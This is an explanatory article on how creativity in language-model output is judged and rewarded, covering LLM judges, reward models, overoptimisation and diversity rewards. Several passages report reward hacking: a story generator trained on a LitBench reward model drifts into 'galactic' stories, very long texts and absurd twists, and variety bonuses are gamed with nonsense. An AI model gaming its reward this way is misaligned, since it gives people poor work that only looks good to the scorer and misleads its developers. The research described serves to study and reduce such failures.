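The developer writes a prompt that contains the artefact, a definition of the quality to rate, a scale and often a rubric that describes what each score means. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) defined surprise for its judge as the ability to astonish the reader, for example with a plot twist. The rubric reserved a 5 for clear, strong evidence and gave mixed evidence a 3. The researchers first requested scores for eleven qualities at once, but switched to a separate request for each quality because the scores tended to rise and fall together.

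In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) got better results by having the judge discuss an artefact's strengths and weaknesses before scoring it. Some developers have the judge choose the better of two artefacts instead of scoring each on a scale, then build a ranking from many such choices.

Researchers usually measure agreement between a model and human raters by rank correlation, which is 1 when both put the works in the same order, 0 when the two orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Rank correlation ignores how high or low the model's scores are overall. A model that gave every machine-written story two extra points could still order the stories correctly within each group, human and machine, while ranking some machine stories above better human ones.

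### Full marks for every model story

In their experiment, published in August 2026, Tutone and colleagues used 100 stories people had posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Five language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote another 100 from other prompts on the forum. A group of 115 volunteers, nearly all native Italian speakers, rated stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities. The judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same stories. Neither the volunteers nor the judge received any information about the authors.

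| Quality | People's rating of human stories | People's rating of model stories | Judge's rating of human stories | Judge's rating of model stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |

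The volunteers' creativity ratings did not differ significantly between the human and model stories. The volunteers rated the model stories significantly higher only for elaboration and authenticity. The judge rated the model stories significantly higher on all eleven qualities. It gave every model story full marks for creativity, so its creativity scores did not distinguish between the five models.

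Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories for the Italian version, which could have made them read more like machine prose and so narrowed the gap that the volunteers saw.

For the human stories, the researchers measured agreement between the judge and the readers with Kendall's tau, which is the share of story pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.23 means that they agreed on the order of 61 or 62 of every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

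Part of the disagreement probably comes from the readers, because each story received only about 2.2 ratings. If these readers agreed with each other as little as the general readers in Chakrabarty's experiment (about 0.08), their averages would have a reliability of 0.16 by the Spearman–Brown formula, and even a judge that scored every story at its true average would reach a tau of only about 0.26. If the readers agreed at 0.3, such a judge could reach about 0.5. The figure for creativity is therefore hard to interpret. The figure for surprise seems to be stronger evidence against the judge, since the same readers' ratings of elaboration did correlate with its scores.

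The judge also used very little of its scale. It gave the 100 human stories an average of 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, so at most ten can have fallen a full point short of the maximum. This left little variation to compare with readers' ratings. The judge's creativity scores varied mainly with elaboration. They had no correlation with surprise, which was among the qualities most closely tied to creativity in people's ratings.

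The study also tested seven automatic metrics: the Creativity Index, perplexity, the variety of a story's words, the variety of meaning between its sentences, and three measures of grammatical repetition. Most of their correlations with people's ratings lay between −0.2 and 0.2. The Creativity Index correlated with rated creativity at 0.07 and with no other quality above 0.11. Perplexity correlated with effectiveness at −0.23, so readers tended to rate more predictable prose as slightly more effective.

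The highest correlation, 0.29, was between repetitive grammar and elaboration. Tutone and colleagues suggest that parallel sentences make a description feel detailed. Length might also explain the correlation, because the metric detects repetition by compressing the text, longer texts usually compress better, and readers may find longer stories more elaborate.

### A preference for machine-written text

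Other judges have also favoured machine writing. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), a test of programs that write literature reviews, experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. A 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one, so these ratings imply that the judge would almost never prefer a human draft. The same judge agreed moderately well with experts (0.55) on the more factual question of whether a review covered the right papers.

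Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, found a similar gap in ratings of scientific hypotheses. On a scale from 1 to 9, DeepSeek-R1 gave hypotheses by language models an average novelty score of 7.30 and those by the scientists who wrote the original papers 6.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 6.67 and 4.36. These figures alone don't prove bias, because the scientists rated only the machine hypotheses, and the models' ideas may have been more novel. The literature reviews are better evidence because experts ranked both kinds of draft.

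One likely cause is that machine text resembles what the judge would write. Tutone and colleagues measured how well Llama could predict the words of each story and compared this with the scores it gave as a judge. Less predictable stories tended to get lower scores on all eleven qualities, including originality and novelty. If the other models' stories were also easier for Llama to predict, that would account for some of their advantage. Polished sentences could also raise the scores, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

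Language-model judges do not always prefer machine text. When *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score film plots from 1 to 5, human plots scored higher on average than machine plots. The machine plots were clearly weaker, and in a check on 100 pairs, people found the human plot more creative 88 times. A judge may therefore recognise a large difference in quality and still favour the machine text when the two are close.

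Author labels are a separate source of error. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) changed the author named on a text and found that the effect varied with both the judge and the document. Claude rated a text about chess 0.77 points higher when it was attributed to a rival company's model, while Gemini rated a text on another subject 0.28 points lower when it was attributed to a rival. Developers can avoid this error by removing authors' names, but doing so did not remove the preference for machine writing in Tutone's experiment.

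### Claims of novelty and signs of popularity

A judge that reads only an artefact cannot directly check whether anybody has done the same thing before, so it may give credit for wording that claims novelty. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, examined 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. They identified 282 three-word phrases used to claim novelty, such as "a novel approach". About one abstract in six contained at least one.

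Abstracts with a phrase claiming novelty received higher quality scores from ChatGPT in all four broad groups of subjects, by 0.08 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The difference was mostly in originality. In health and life sciences, these abstracts scored 0.116 points higher for originality but only 0.023 higher for significance and 0.002 higher for rigour. Abstracts that claimed novelty in more than one way scored even higher.

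Kousha and Thelwall warn that the phrases may not have caused the higher scores, because researchers with new results have good reason to call them new. Expert scores for each article would have helped to test this, but the assessment body had deleted them, so the researchers used the average score of each article's department. Compared with those averages, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases more favourably than other articles in 33 of 34 subject areas. However, a department's average cannot show whether a particular article was original.

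Experiments that change only the wording give better evidence that wording affects scores. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which language models rewrote 120 conference papers to make their novelty claims sound more confident or cautious. Five LLM reviewers generally scored the confident versions higher and the cautious versions lower, though the size of the effect varied between models. Nearly all such experiments use machine learning papers, so the effect may differ in other fields.

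Information about a product's popularity, by contrast, changed people's ratings but not the models'. In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (July 2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues reported an experiment with 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Some participants read a plain description of a product, while others read the same description with one extra sentence about its brand, market, fashionability, social approval or credibility. Six language models rated both versions.

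On a seven-point scale, the extra sentence raised people's creativity ratings by 0.18 on average and the models' by a nonsignificant 0.01. Fashionability had the largest effect on people, at 0.33, followed by brand at 0.29. The effect on people may be somewhat inflated, because participants who saw an extra sentence stayed in the analysis only if they remembered it.

Whether the models were wrong to ignore this information depends on what the score is for. A fashionable brand does not make a lamp more inventive, so a jury comparing designs might want a judge that ignores brands. But a company that wants to know how customers will see its lamp would get a misleading answer from that judge.

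### Which standards the models apply

Lyu and colleagues chose the Kickstarter test after asking the six models how important various features are to a product's creativity. Earlier research had identified 26 standards that people use. They count 17 of these as shared by the models on average, and find that the models differ most from people on social and commercial context.

By the published figures, only 11 of the 17 standards meet the paper's stated rule, which requires the whole margin of error around a standard's average importance to lie above the midpoint of the scale. For the other six, including surprise, only the average lies above the midpoint. Feasibility falls below it. Novelty standards averaged 6.07 out of 7 for importance and usefulness standards 4.13, so a developer who asks only for a creativity score may get something close to a novelty score. Human raters also give novelty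 more weight when they rate creativity, but probably not when they say what they like.

A model may not score ideas by the standards it states. Lyu and colleagues therefore had the six models and three trained people rate 1,103 ideas for solving business problems and saving water. The models' average ratings correlated with the people's at 0.50. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.41 to 0.52 and tended to be higher for models with more human-like standards, though six models are too few to establish why.

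The models' combined ratings correlated at 0.50 with the average of the three trained raters, which made them only slightly less useful than another trained rater's would have been, at least for short practical ideas written by people. Two of the trained raters correlated with each other at about 0.45, and at that level of agreement, a fourth would be expected to correlate at about 0.57 with the average of the three.

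### The same measures in three domains

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* tested whether measures that work in one domain work in others. It compared creative and uncreative examples of film plots, solutions to practical problems and introductions to research papers. The first number in each pair below is the average for the creative examples.

| Creative and uncreative examples | Creativity Index | Perplexity | LLM judge |
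|---|---|---|---|
| Plots by people and by language models | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 2.69 / 2.02 |
| Unconventional and conventional solutions | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 3.02 / 2.60 |
| Accepted and rejected papers | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 2.84 / 2.85 |

The Creativity Index distinguished more creative from less creative work only for the plots, and perplexity did not do so reliably in any domain. A fourth measure, the repetition of grammatical patterns, was lower for human plots but slightly higher for unconventional solutions and accepted papers. The LLM judge did best, clearly distinguishing the two groups in two domains. Its failure on the papers is hard to interpret because conference acceptance is a weak sign of creativity, even though the researchers matched accepted and rejected papers for soundness and presentation.

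The paper concludes that the judge was little better than chance, but for the plots this result depends on the cut-off. The researchers counted a plot as creative if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Only three of 150 human plots and none of the machine plots passed, which gives an accuracy of 51%. The judge was too strict for that cut-off, but it ranked the plots reasonably well. If the scores in the table follow bell curves, a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen machine plot about three times in four.

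The judge's instability is a more serious fault. Asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" led to contradictory answers for about a fifth of the solutions. When the judge evaluated 20 solutions three times each, only 40% got the same verdict every time, and more than half of those verdicts were wrong. Twenty solutions is a small sample, but a developer can easily repeat this check before trusting a judge.

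### Why some judges agree with experts

Saakyan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, because GPT-5's counts of novel expressions predicted experts' preferences slightly better than the Creativity Index did. The two differed by less than two points on a standard measure of statistical fit, which is too small a lead to matter much by itself. But both measures had some predictive value, whereas the Creativity Index and the LLM judge did poorly in Tutone's experiment, and that difference needs explaining.

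Differences in texts and raters may explain much of the variation in these results. In Saakyan's test, each pair contained two imitations of the same famous author, one by a trained writer and one by a model. If the three experts mostly preferred the human passages, as trained readers did in a similar experiment by Chakrabarty's group, then any measure that distinguishes human from machine text, as the Creativity Index does, would predict their choices. Tutone's volunteers liked human and machine stories about equally, so distinguishing the two did not help predict their preferences. GPT-5's counts predicted online voters' choices less well, perhaps because those voters were comparing two machine-written passages.

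GPT-5 also had a narrower task than Tutone's judge. It listed the novel expressions in a passage, and the researchers divided the number of expressions by the passage's length. This measure has no maximum score for every good passage to reach. Narrow tasks can still be hard, though, and GPT-5's counts of expressions that did not fit their context did not predict the experts' preferences at all.

Agreement between model judges and people also depends on which quality they are rating. *CLIN* compared seven judges with five human annotators on 200 short Persian texts. The average correlation was about 0.40 for originality, whether a person or a model had written the text, but only 0.07 for attractiveness. For overall creativity, it was 0.34 on human texts and 0.20 on machine texts. Giving the judge examples of human ratings did not help.

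Newer judges probably do better than Llama 3.3. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several models scored 72 research ideas. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' scores at 0.59, about as well as the experts' scores did with each other (0.57), while the smaller Qwen3.8-27B reached 0.43. This is the best evidence that a current model can stand in for an expert when ranking ideas. However, machines had generated all 72 ideas, so the test could not show whether a judge prefers machine writing to human writing.

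A judge may also do better when it compares artefacts than when it scores them one at a time. Bao and colleagues collected 25,139 sets of expert ratings and found that the model judges placed nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the experts rated weak ones harshly. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores hardly changed this. The judges' individual scores were close to chance at predicting which of two hypotheses an expert would find more novel. When the judges compared the two directly, they were right 53% to 61% of the time, but their answers changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

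Two smaller tests also favour comparison. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time, though the test had just ten pairs. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025) ranked 90 poems by where they had appeared. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o matched that ranking better than non-expert people did, especially when they judged the poems in small batches and could compare a few at once.

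Comparing outputs with a fixed reference text has produced mixed results. *RAVEL* (2026) tested a judge against 36 expert annotators, and a high-quality reference improved agreement more than a rubric did. In *CLIN*, references made judges less reliable, and the result depended heavily on which reference the researchers chose.

Training a judge on experts' decisions seems more promising than rewording its prompt. Bao and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, on pairs of hypotheses that scientists had rated. On new pairs in biology, it chose the one the scientist found more novel 69% of the time. Independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, although they were judging whole papers, not single hypotheses. The scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected their ratings. Bao and colleagues also point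 out that such a model learns the field's current taste, so it will need retraining as that taste changes.

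## What happens when a creativity score becomes a training target

A model trained on people's decisions can rank existing artefacts. Developers often also use its scores to train a second model to write better, and Goodhart's law then applies to those scores.

### From comparisons to a reward

The usual starting point is a large set of comparisons in which people chose the better of two texts. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its comparisons from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, where users post stories for a shared prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and treated the one with clearly more upvotes as the winner. Older stories have had longer to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the newer story won. The longer story won in 65% of these pairs, so they dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories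 won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

Researchers then fit a reward model, which reads one text and returns one number. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two of these numbers into the probability that people prefer text A to text B:

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the probability that a reader chooses A is 73%. If the scores are equal, it is 50%. Fitting adjusts the model until it gives people's actual choices the highest possible probability. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. Like an average rating, the score doesn't show how much readers disagree.

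The best LitBench reward model matched the upvotes on 78% of the test pairs, against 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without special training. The reward model did less well on machine-written stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the reward model's top-ranked story with its bottom-ranked one. They chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 78%, because upvotes combine many readers' opinions while the second test counted individual choices. Still, if the ranking was sound, people should have found it fairly easy to tell the best of 64 stories from the worst.

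The last step is reinforcement learning. The generator writes several texts for each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes above-average texts more likely and below-average ones less likely. If four stories score 3, 5, 6 and 10, the average is 6, so the update raises the probability of the last story and lowers that of the first two. This can continue for thousands of stories without anyone reading them.

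Early in training, higher scores usually go with better texts. But strong optimisation leads the model to produce kinds of text that the reward model's training data hardly covered, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, and superficial features then dominate the score. Long stories are an obvious example for LitBench, because Fein and colleagues removed those over 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 1,500 words. They balanced length carefully below that limit, but the data contain no comparisons that show how a 2,500-word story should score.

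### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this failure develops. Paying people to rate the output at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label the better text in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. Finally, they optimised text against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the text had improved.

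They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-*n* sampling, generates *n* texts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured how far each method had moved the output from the original generator's by *d*, the square root of the relative entropy between the two. The gold score *R* followed these curves:

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

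Here α describes the early gain and β the later damage. For best-of-*n*, the distance depends only on *n*, since *d*² = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score peaks at a distance of 2:

| Texts to choose from | Distance *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A developer with these values would do better choosing from 100 texts than from 60,000, even though the chosen text's proxy score would keep rising as the number of texts grew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 texts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

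Random error in the proxy could not have caused the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus unrelated noise, both following bell curves with the same spread. A text that scores 4 points above the mean then has an expected quality 2 points above the mean. Expected quality rises half as fast as the score, so it never falls as the score increases. A decline in quality requires a different kind of error, such as a reward model consistently giving too much credit to some feature of high-scoring texts.

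Larger proxy models and more comparisons delayed or reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Developers often penalize a model for moving far from the original generator, but in these experiments the penalty only acted like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that generator, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

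The gold model was itself a language model, so the study shows how optimising for one model's preferences can fail when judged by another's. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to training methods that use people's comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Using GPT-4 as the judge, it found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

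### Training a story generator on LitBench

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues tested this on fiction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, published in October 2026. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to raise its score from the LitBench reward model, using prompts from LitBench. Training ran for 200 steps, and at each step the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts.

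The researchers also checked the generator on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a benchmark that played no part in the reward. Versions of the generator saved during training each wrote 96 stories. The language model GLM 5.2 rated the stories on 22 criteria, and these ratings combine into a score from 0 to 100.

In a second run, the reward also included penalties that changed during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 read 32 recent stories with their reward scores and looked for bad habits in the high-scoring ones. It could add one penalty at a time, and only if the habit appeared in stories for at least two prompts. A smaller model then checked every new story against the list:

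training reward = reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

A story that scores 12 but triggers three penalties gets 10.5, so it now ranks below a story that scores 11 and triggers none. The method drops a penalty once the sampled stories no longer trigger it.

| Reward used in training | Best EQ-Bench score | EQ-Bench score at step 200 | Average reward-model score late in training |
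|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while the EQ-Bench score peaked and then fell by 4.1 points. Taken at face value, the difference between the final reward scores implies that readers would prefer the stories from the model trained without penalties about 78% of the time, but the outside judge rated those stories lower.

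By the end of the run without penalties, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The share of the generator's reasoning that mentioned the WritingPrompts forum also grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward model scored only the finished stories.

The 15 penalties from the second run describe other habits that the reward seemed to encourage:

- Stories ran past 2,000 or even 2,500 words, repeating the same confrontation or adding one epilogue after another.
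- The stakes grew absurdly large. In one story, a sheep was a "world anchor" that kept a continent from being destroyed.
- Characters lectured each other on philosophy, and villains changed their minds after one short speech.
- A late twist revealed that the hero's shameful act had secretly saved many lives.
- Some stories contained garbled words or changed a character's name partway through.

The very long stories fall outside the range of lengths that LitBench covers, but the twists may come from preferences in LitBench itself. When Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs from it, they noticed that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. A reward model could easily learn to favour twists without learning what makes one work, and training would then produce more and bigger twists.

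The penalties repaired much of the damage, raising the EQ-Bench score at step 200 by 5.7 points. They also raised the peak score, so they did more than delay the decline. But the score ended 1.6 points below its peak, and the method can penalise a habit only after it has begun to spread.

GLM 5.2 both proposed the penalties and judged the benchmark, so part of the improvement may come from avoiding things that GLM 5.2 in particular marks down. The researchers also trained a model to write counselling replies, and two other judges confirmed that penalties helped there. They did not repeat this check for stories, and no human readers rated the stories. The evidence of reward hacking is stronger than the evidence for how much the penalties reduced it, because anyone can see without a judge that stories for nearly every prompt turned galactic.

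Baldo and colleagues tried to correct the counselling task's reward model by retraining it with about 15,000 added pairs that contrasted good replies with replies showing the exploited habits. When they trained the generator again, the benchmark score rose and fell as before, though the bad habits were mostly new. The original and retrained reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs, 78.5% and 78.6%, so a developer could not have used test accuracy to tell whether either model was safe to train on.

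### Good scores in a uniform pool

Even if a generator doesn't produce bizarre stories, training can make its output less varied. An ordinary preference reward scores each artefact separately, so a story gets the same score even if the generator has already written it for a thousand other people.

Suppose a program suggests four uses for a brick, with combined scores for novelty and usefulness of 0.72, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.69. If it suggests each equally often, the average score is 0.70 and two users have a one-in-four chance of getting the same idea. If training makes it always suggest the highest-scoring one, a candle stand, the average rises to 0.72 but every user gets the same idea.

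If the reference set is fixed, the novelty part of the score does not prevent the program from repeating the same answer. The candle stand stays just as rare among the human answers in the set, no matter how often the program gives it. Repetition would lower the score only if the reference set included the program's own recent answers, or if the reward had a separate term for variety.

In this example, differences of only 0.02 and 0.03 eliminate three good ideas, so the reward model would have to measure very small differences accurately. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested six reward models on answers that were each rated by 25 people. The models' scores correlated less well with the average human ratings when the answers were of similar quality. Part of this drop is automatic, because correlations tend to shrink when the items being compared differ less. But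 the problem remains in practice, because a good generator mostly produces answers of similar quality.

### Typicality bias

The people who compare texts may also push the generator towards familiar answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They represent people's preferences as

reward = true quality + α × log *p*

where *p* is the probability that the original model would write the text, used as a measure of how typical it is. If α is positive, people give extra credit for typical text.

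Training usually balances the reward against a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. When several answers have the same true quality, their optimal probabilities are the original ones raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β and rescaled to sum to 1. The table shows the effect on four equally good metaphors for time, with invented starting probabilities.

| Time is like a ... | Before training | α equal to β (γ = 2) | α four times β (γ = 5) |
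|---|---|---|---|
| River | 40% | 53% | 79% |
| Thief | 30% | 30% | 19% |
| Weaver | 20% | 13% | 2% |
| Candle | 10% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Chance that two answers match | 30% | 39% | 66% |

The river metaphor comes to dominate the model's outputs, although no reader thinks it is better than the candle metaphor. A smaller β makes this worse because it weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

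To test whether people have this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more predictable answer as more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 when one language model measured predictability and 0.65 when another did, both clearly above zero.

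This is good evidence that raters favour predictable text, but equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and raters may favour predictable text because it is clearer. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the test used the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. The data therefore support the direction of the effect but don't show how much variety it removes.

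Measurements at different stages of training suggest that biased preferences are only part of the cause. Zhang and colleagues asked successive versions of a 70-billion-parameter model to continue poems, and measured variety as 1 minus the average embedding similarity. Variety fell from 45.4% in the original model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, so more than half of it was lost before preference training began. Preference training then reduced it to 10.8%.

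Other studies report conflicting effects of fine-tuning on variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuned models can be too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

Some repetition comes from the training examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Zhang and colleagues report a similar case whose source is unknown. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three versions of a story in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves one side of the bed cold.

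Trained models can still produce some of the missing alternatives. Zhang and colleagues recovered about two-thirds of the original variety in the poem experiment by asking for several answers with their probabilities. People also rated jokes requested this way as more varied, at 3.01 on a four-point scale compared with 1.83 for jokes requested one at a time. But jokes requested five at a time without probabilities scored 2.93, so the probabilities added little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that requesting probabilities worked about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once.

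### Similar answers from different models

Jiang and colleagues used 100 open-ended requests, based on real conversations with chatbots, to test whether using several models gives more variety. They studied more than 70 language models and reported 25 in detail, each of which answered every request 50 times.

Similarity here is the cosine between embeddings. The average similarity among a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success, beginning "Empower Your Journey".

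Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of about 0.1, but this is too low a baseline for these figures because any two relevant answers to the same request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang's tests, 61% of all pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times that share. The models seem to repeat ideas, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

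Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time and labelled the ideas directly. Of 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. People have used this metaphor since antiquity, so the high share might reflect human habits as well as training. They tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models and did not use them as a baseline.

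Repetition by models can also affect the people who work with them. A Penn State experiment, which McAuliffe (2026) describes in *Q&A*, compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. Partners took turns listing uses for everyday objects and writing stories. The human pairs produced about 10 uses per object, and the people with AI produced about 12. The chatbot's ideas were also longer, at about 13 words compared with three. Work done with AI looked more original at first, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

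When the researchers pooled everyone's ideas, those from people working with AI were more alike. The ideas these people contributed themselves were also less varied than those of people with a human partner, so the chatbot's ideas were not the only cause. Clin Lai, one of the researchers, suggests that people may have been less engaged when working with AI. Repeating the experiment with a chatbot that gives more varied answers would help show how much of the sameness comes from the model and how much from the person working with it.

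## Rewards that pay for variety only when quality is high enough

An obvious way to stop a generator from repeating itself is to add a variety bonus to its training reward. The generator writes several answers to each request, and each answer gets extra reward for differing from the others. The bonus usually depends on embedding distance, which the generator can increase without adding new ideas. It can answer a different question, switch languages halfway, print broken formatting or pad the answer with irrelevant remarks.

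*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026), a paper on training language models for both quality and variety, tests such a bonus. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the bonus alone. Its answers to the same request had an average embedding distance of 0.993, where identical answers score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. Under the instructions that produced this variety, its accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following was 10.7%, compared with 56.6% for the model without this training.

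When a reward adds a quality score to a variety bonus, enough variety can make up for any loss of quality. The sum worked only when the bonus had a small weight. With a weight of 1, accuracy was 68.0%, but the average distance rose only from 0.145 before training to 0.204. With a weight of 10, the distance rose to 0.976 and accuracy fell to 5.7%.

### The reward term by term

The paper's own method, MoDA, has the model write six answers to each request, each under a different instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, so training determines how they differ. The reward for each answer is

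reward = quality reward + 100 × gate × diversity score − penalties

For the quality reward, a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2 gives the answer a score, *s*. Some requests tend to get higher scores than others, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each one, using five answers from the untrained model:

threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

quality reward = μ × tanh[(*s* − threshold) / (γ × (average score − lowest score))]

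The tanh function is 0 at the threshold and levels off at −1 and 1, so the reward for an excellent answer is only slightly higher than for a very good one. A tiny constant, left out here, prevents division by zero.

The gate is 1 if *s* reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. An answer's diversity score is (1 − cosine)/2, where the cosine is taken with the most similar of the other five answers. Two near-copies therefore score close to 0, even if a third answer is very different from both. The penalties apply to answers that are longer than 512 tokens, are in the wrong language, have faulty formatting, or mention the role.

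Suppose someone asks for a use for a brick, and the untrained model's answers scored 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. If α is 0.5 and γ and μ are 1, the threshold is 3. The table shows three invented answers. The candle answer loses a point for being long-winded.

| Answer | Score | Quality reward | Diversity score | Penalty | Reward | Reward without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a garden wall | 5 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0 | 5.76 | 5.76 |
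| Stand candles on it | 4 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 1 | 19.46 | 19.46 |
| "Brick seventeen soup the moon" | 1 | −0.76 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.76 | 39.24 |

If the other three answers also suggest walls and earn 5.76 each, the average reward is 6.96, so training makes only the candle stand more likely. Without the gate, the average would be 13.62 and training would boost the nonsense most.

The gate makes quality nearly pass-or-fail. With these settings, the quality reward can add at most 1 point to an answer that passes, and an increase of 0.01 in the diversity score also adds 1 point.

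### What the gated model gained and lost

With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B's average embedding distance on new open-ended requests rose from 0.132 to 0.482 after training. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 0.274. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on the seven standard tests also rose, from 62.9% to 73.2%. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades and the original named about 18.

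The accuracy figure is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses it as the quality score for the open-ended requests, but it comes from different questions, which the model answered without roles. Three other tasks have quality scores for the varied answers themselves:

| Model | Creative requests, before / after | Scientific hypotheses, before / after | Proposed papers, before / after |
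|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 4.58 / 5.47 | 4.03 / 3.80 | 4.25 / 3.96 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 4.90 / 3.39 | 3.93 / 3.71 | 3.79 / 3.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.80 / 6.17 | 3.60 / 3.65 | 2.62 / 2.54 |
| GLM-4-9B | 4.14 / 2.70 | 3.75 / 3.68 | 2.57 / 2.58 |

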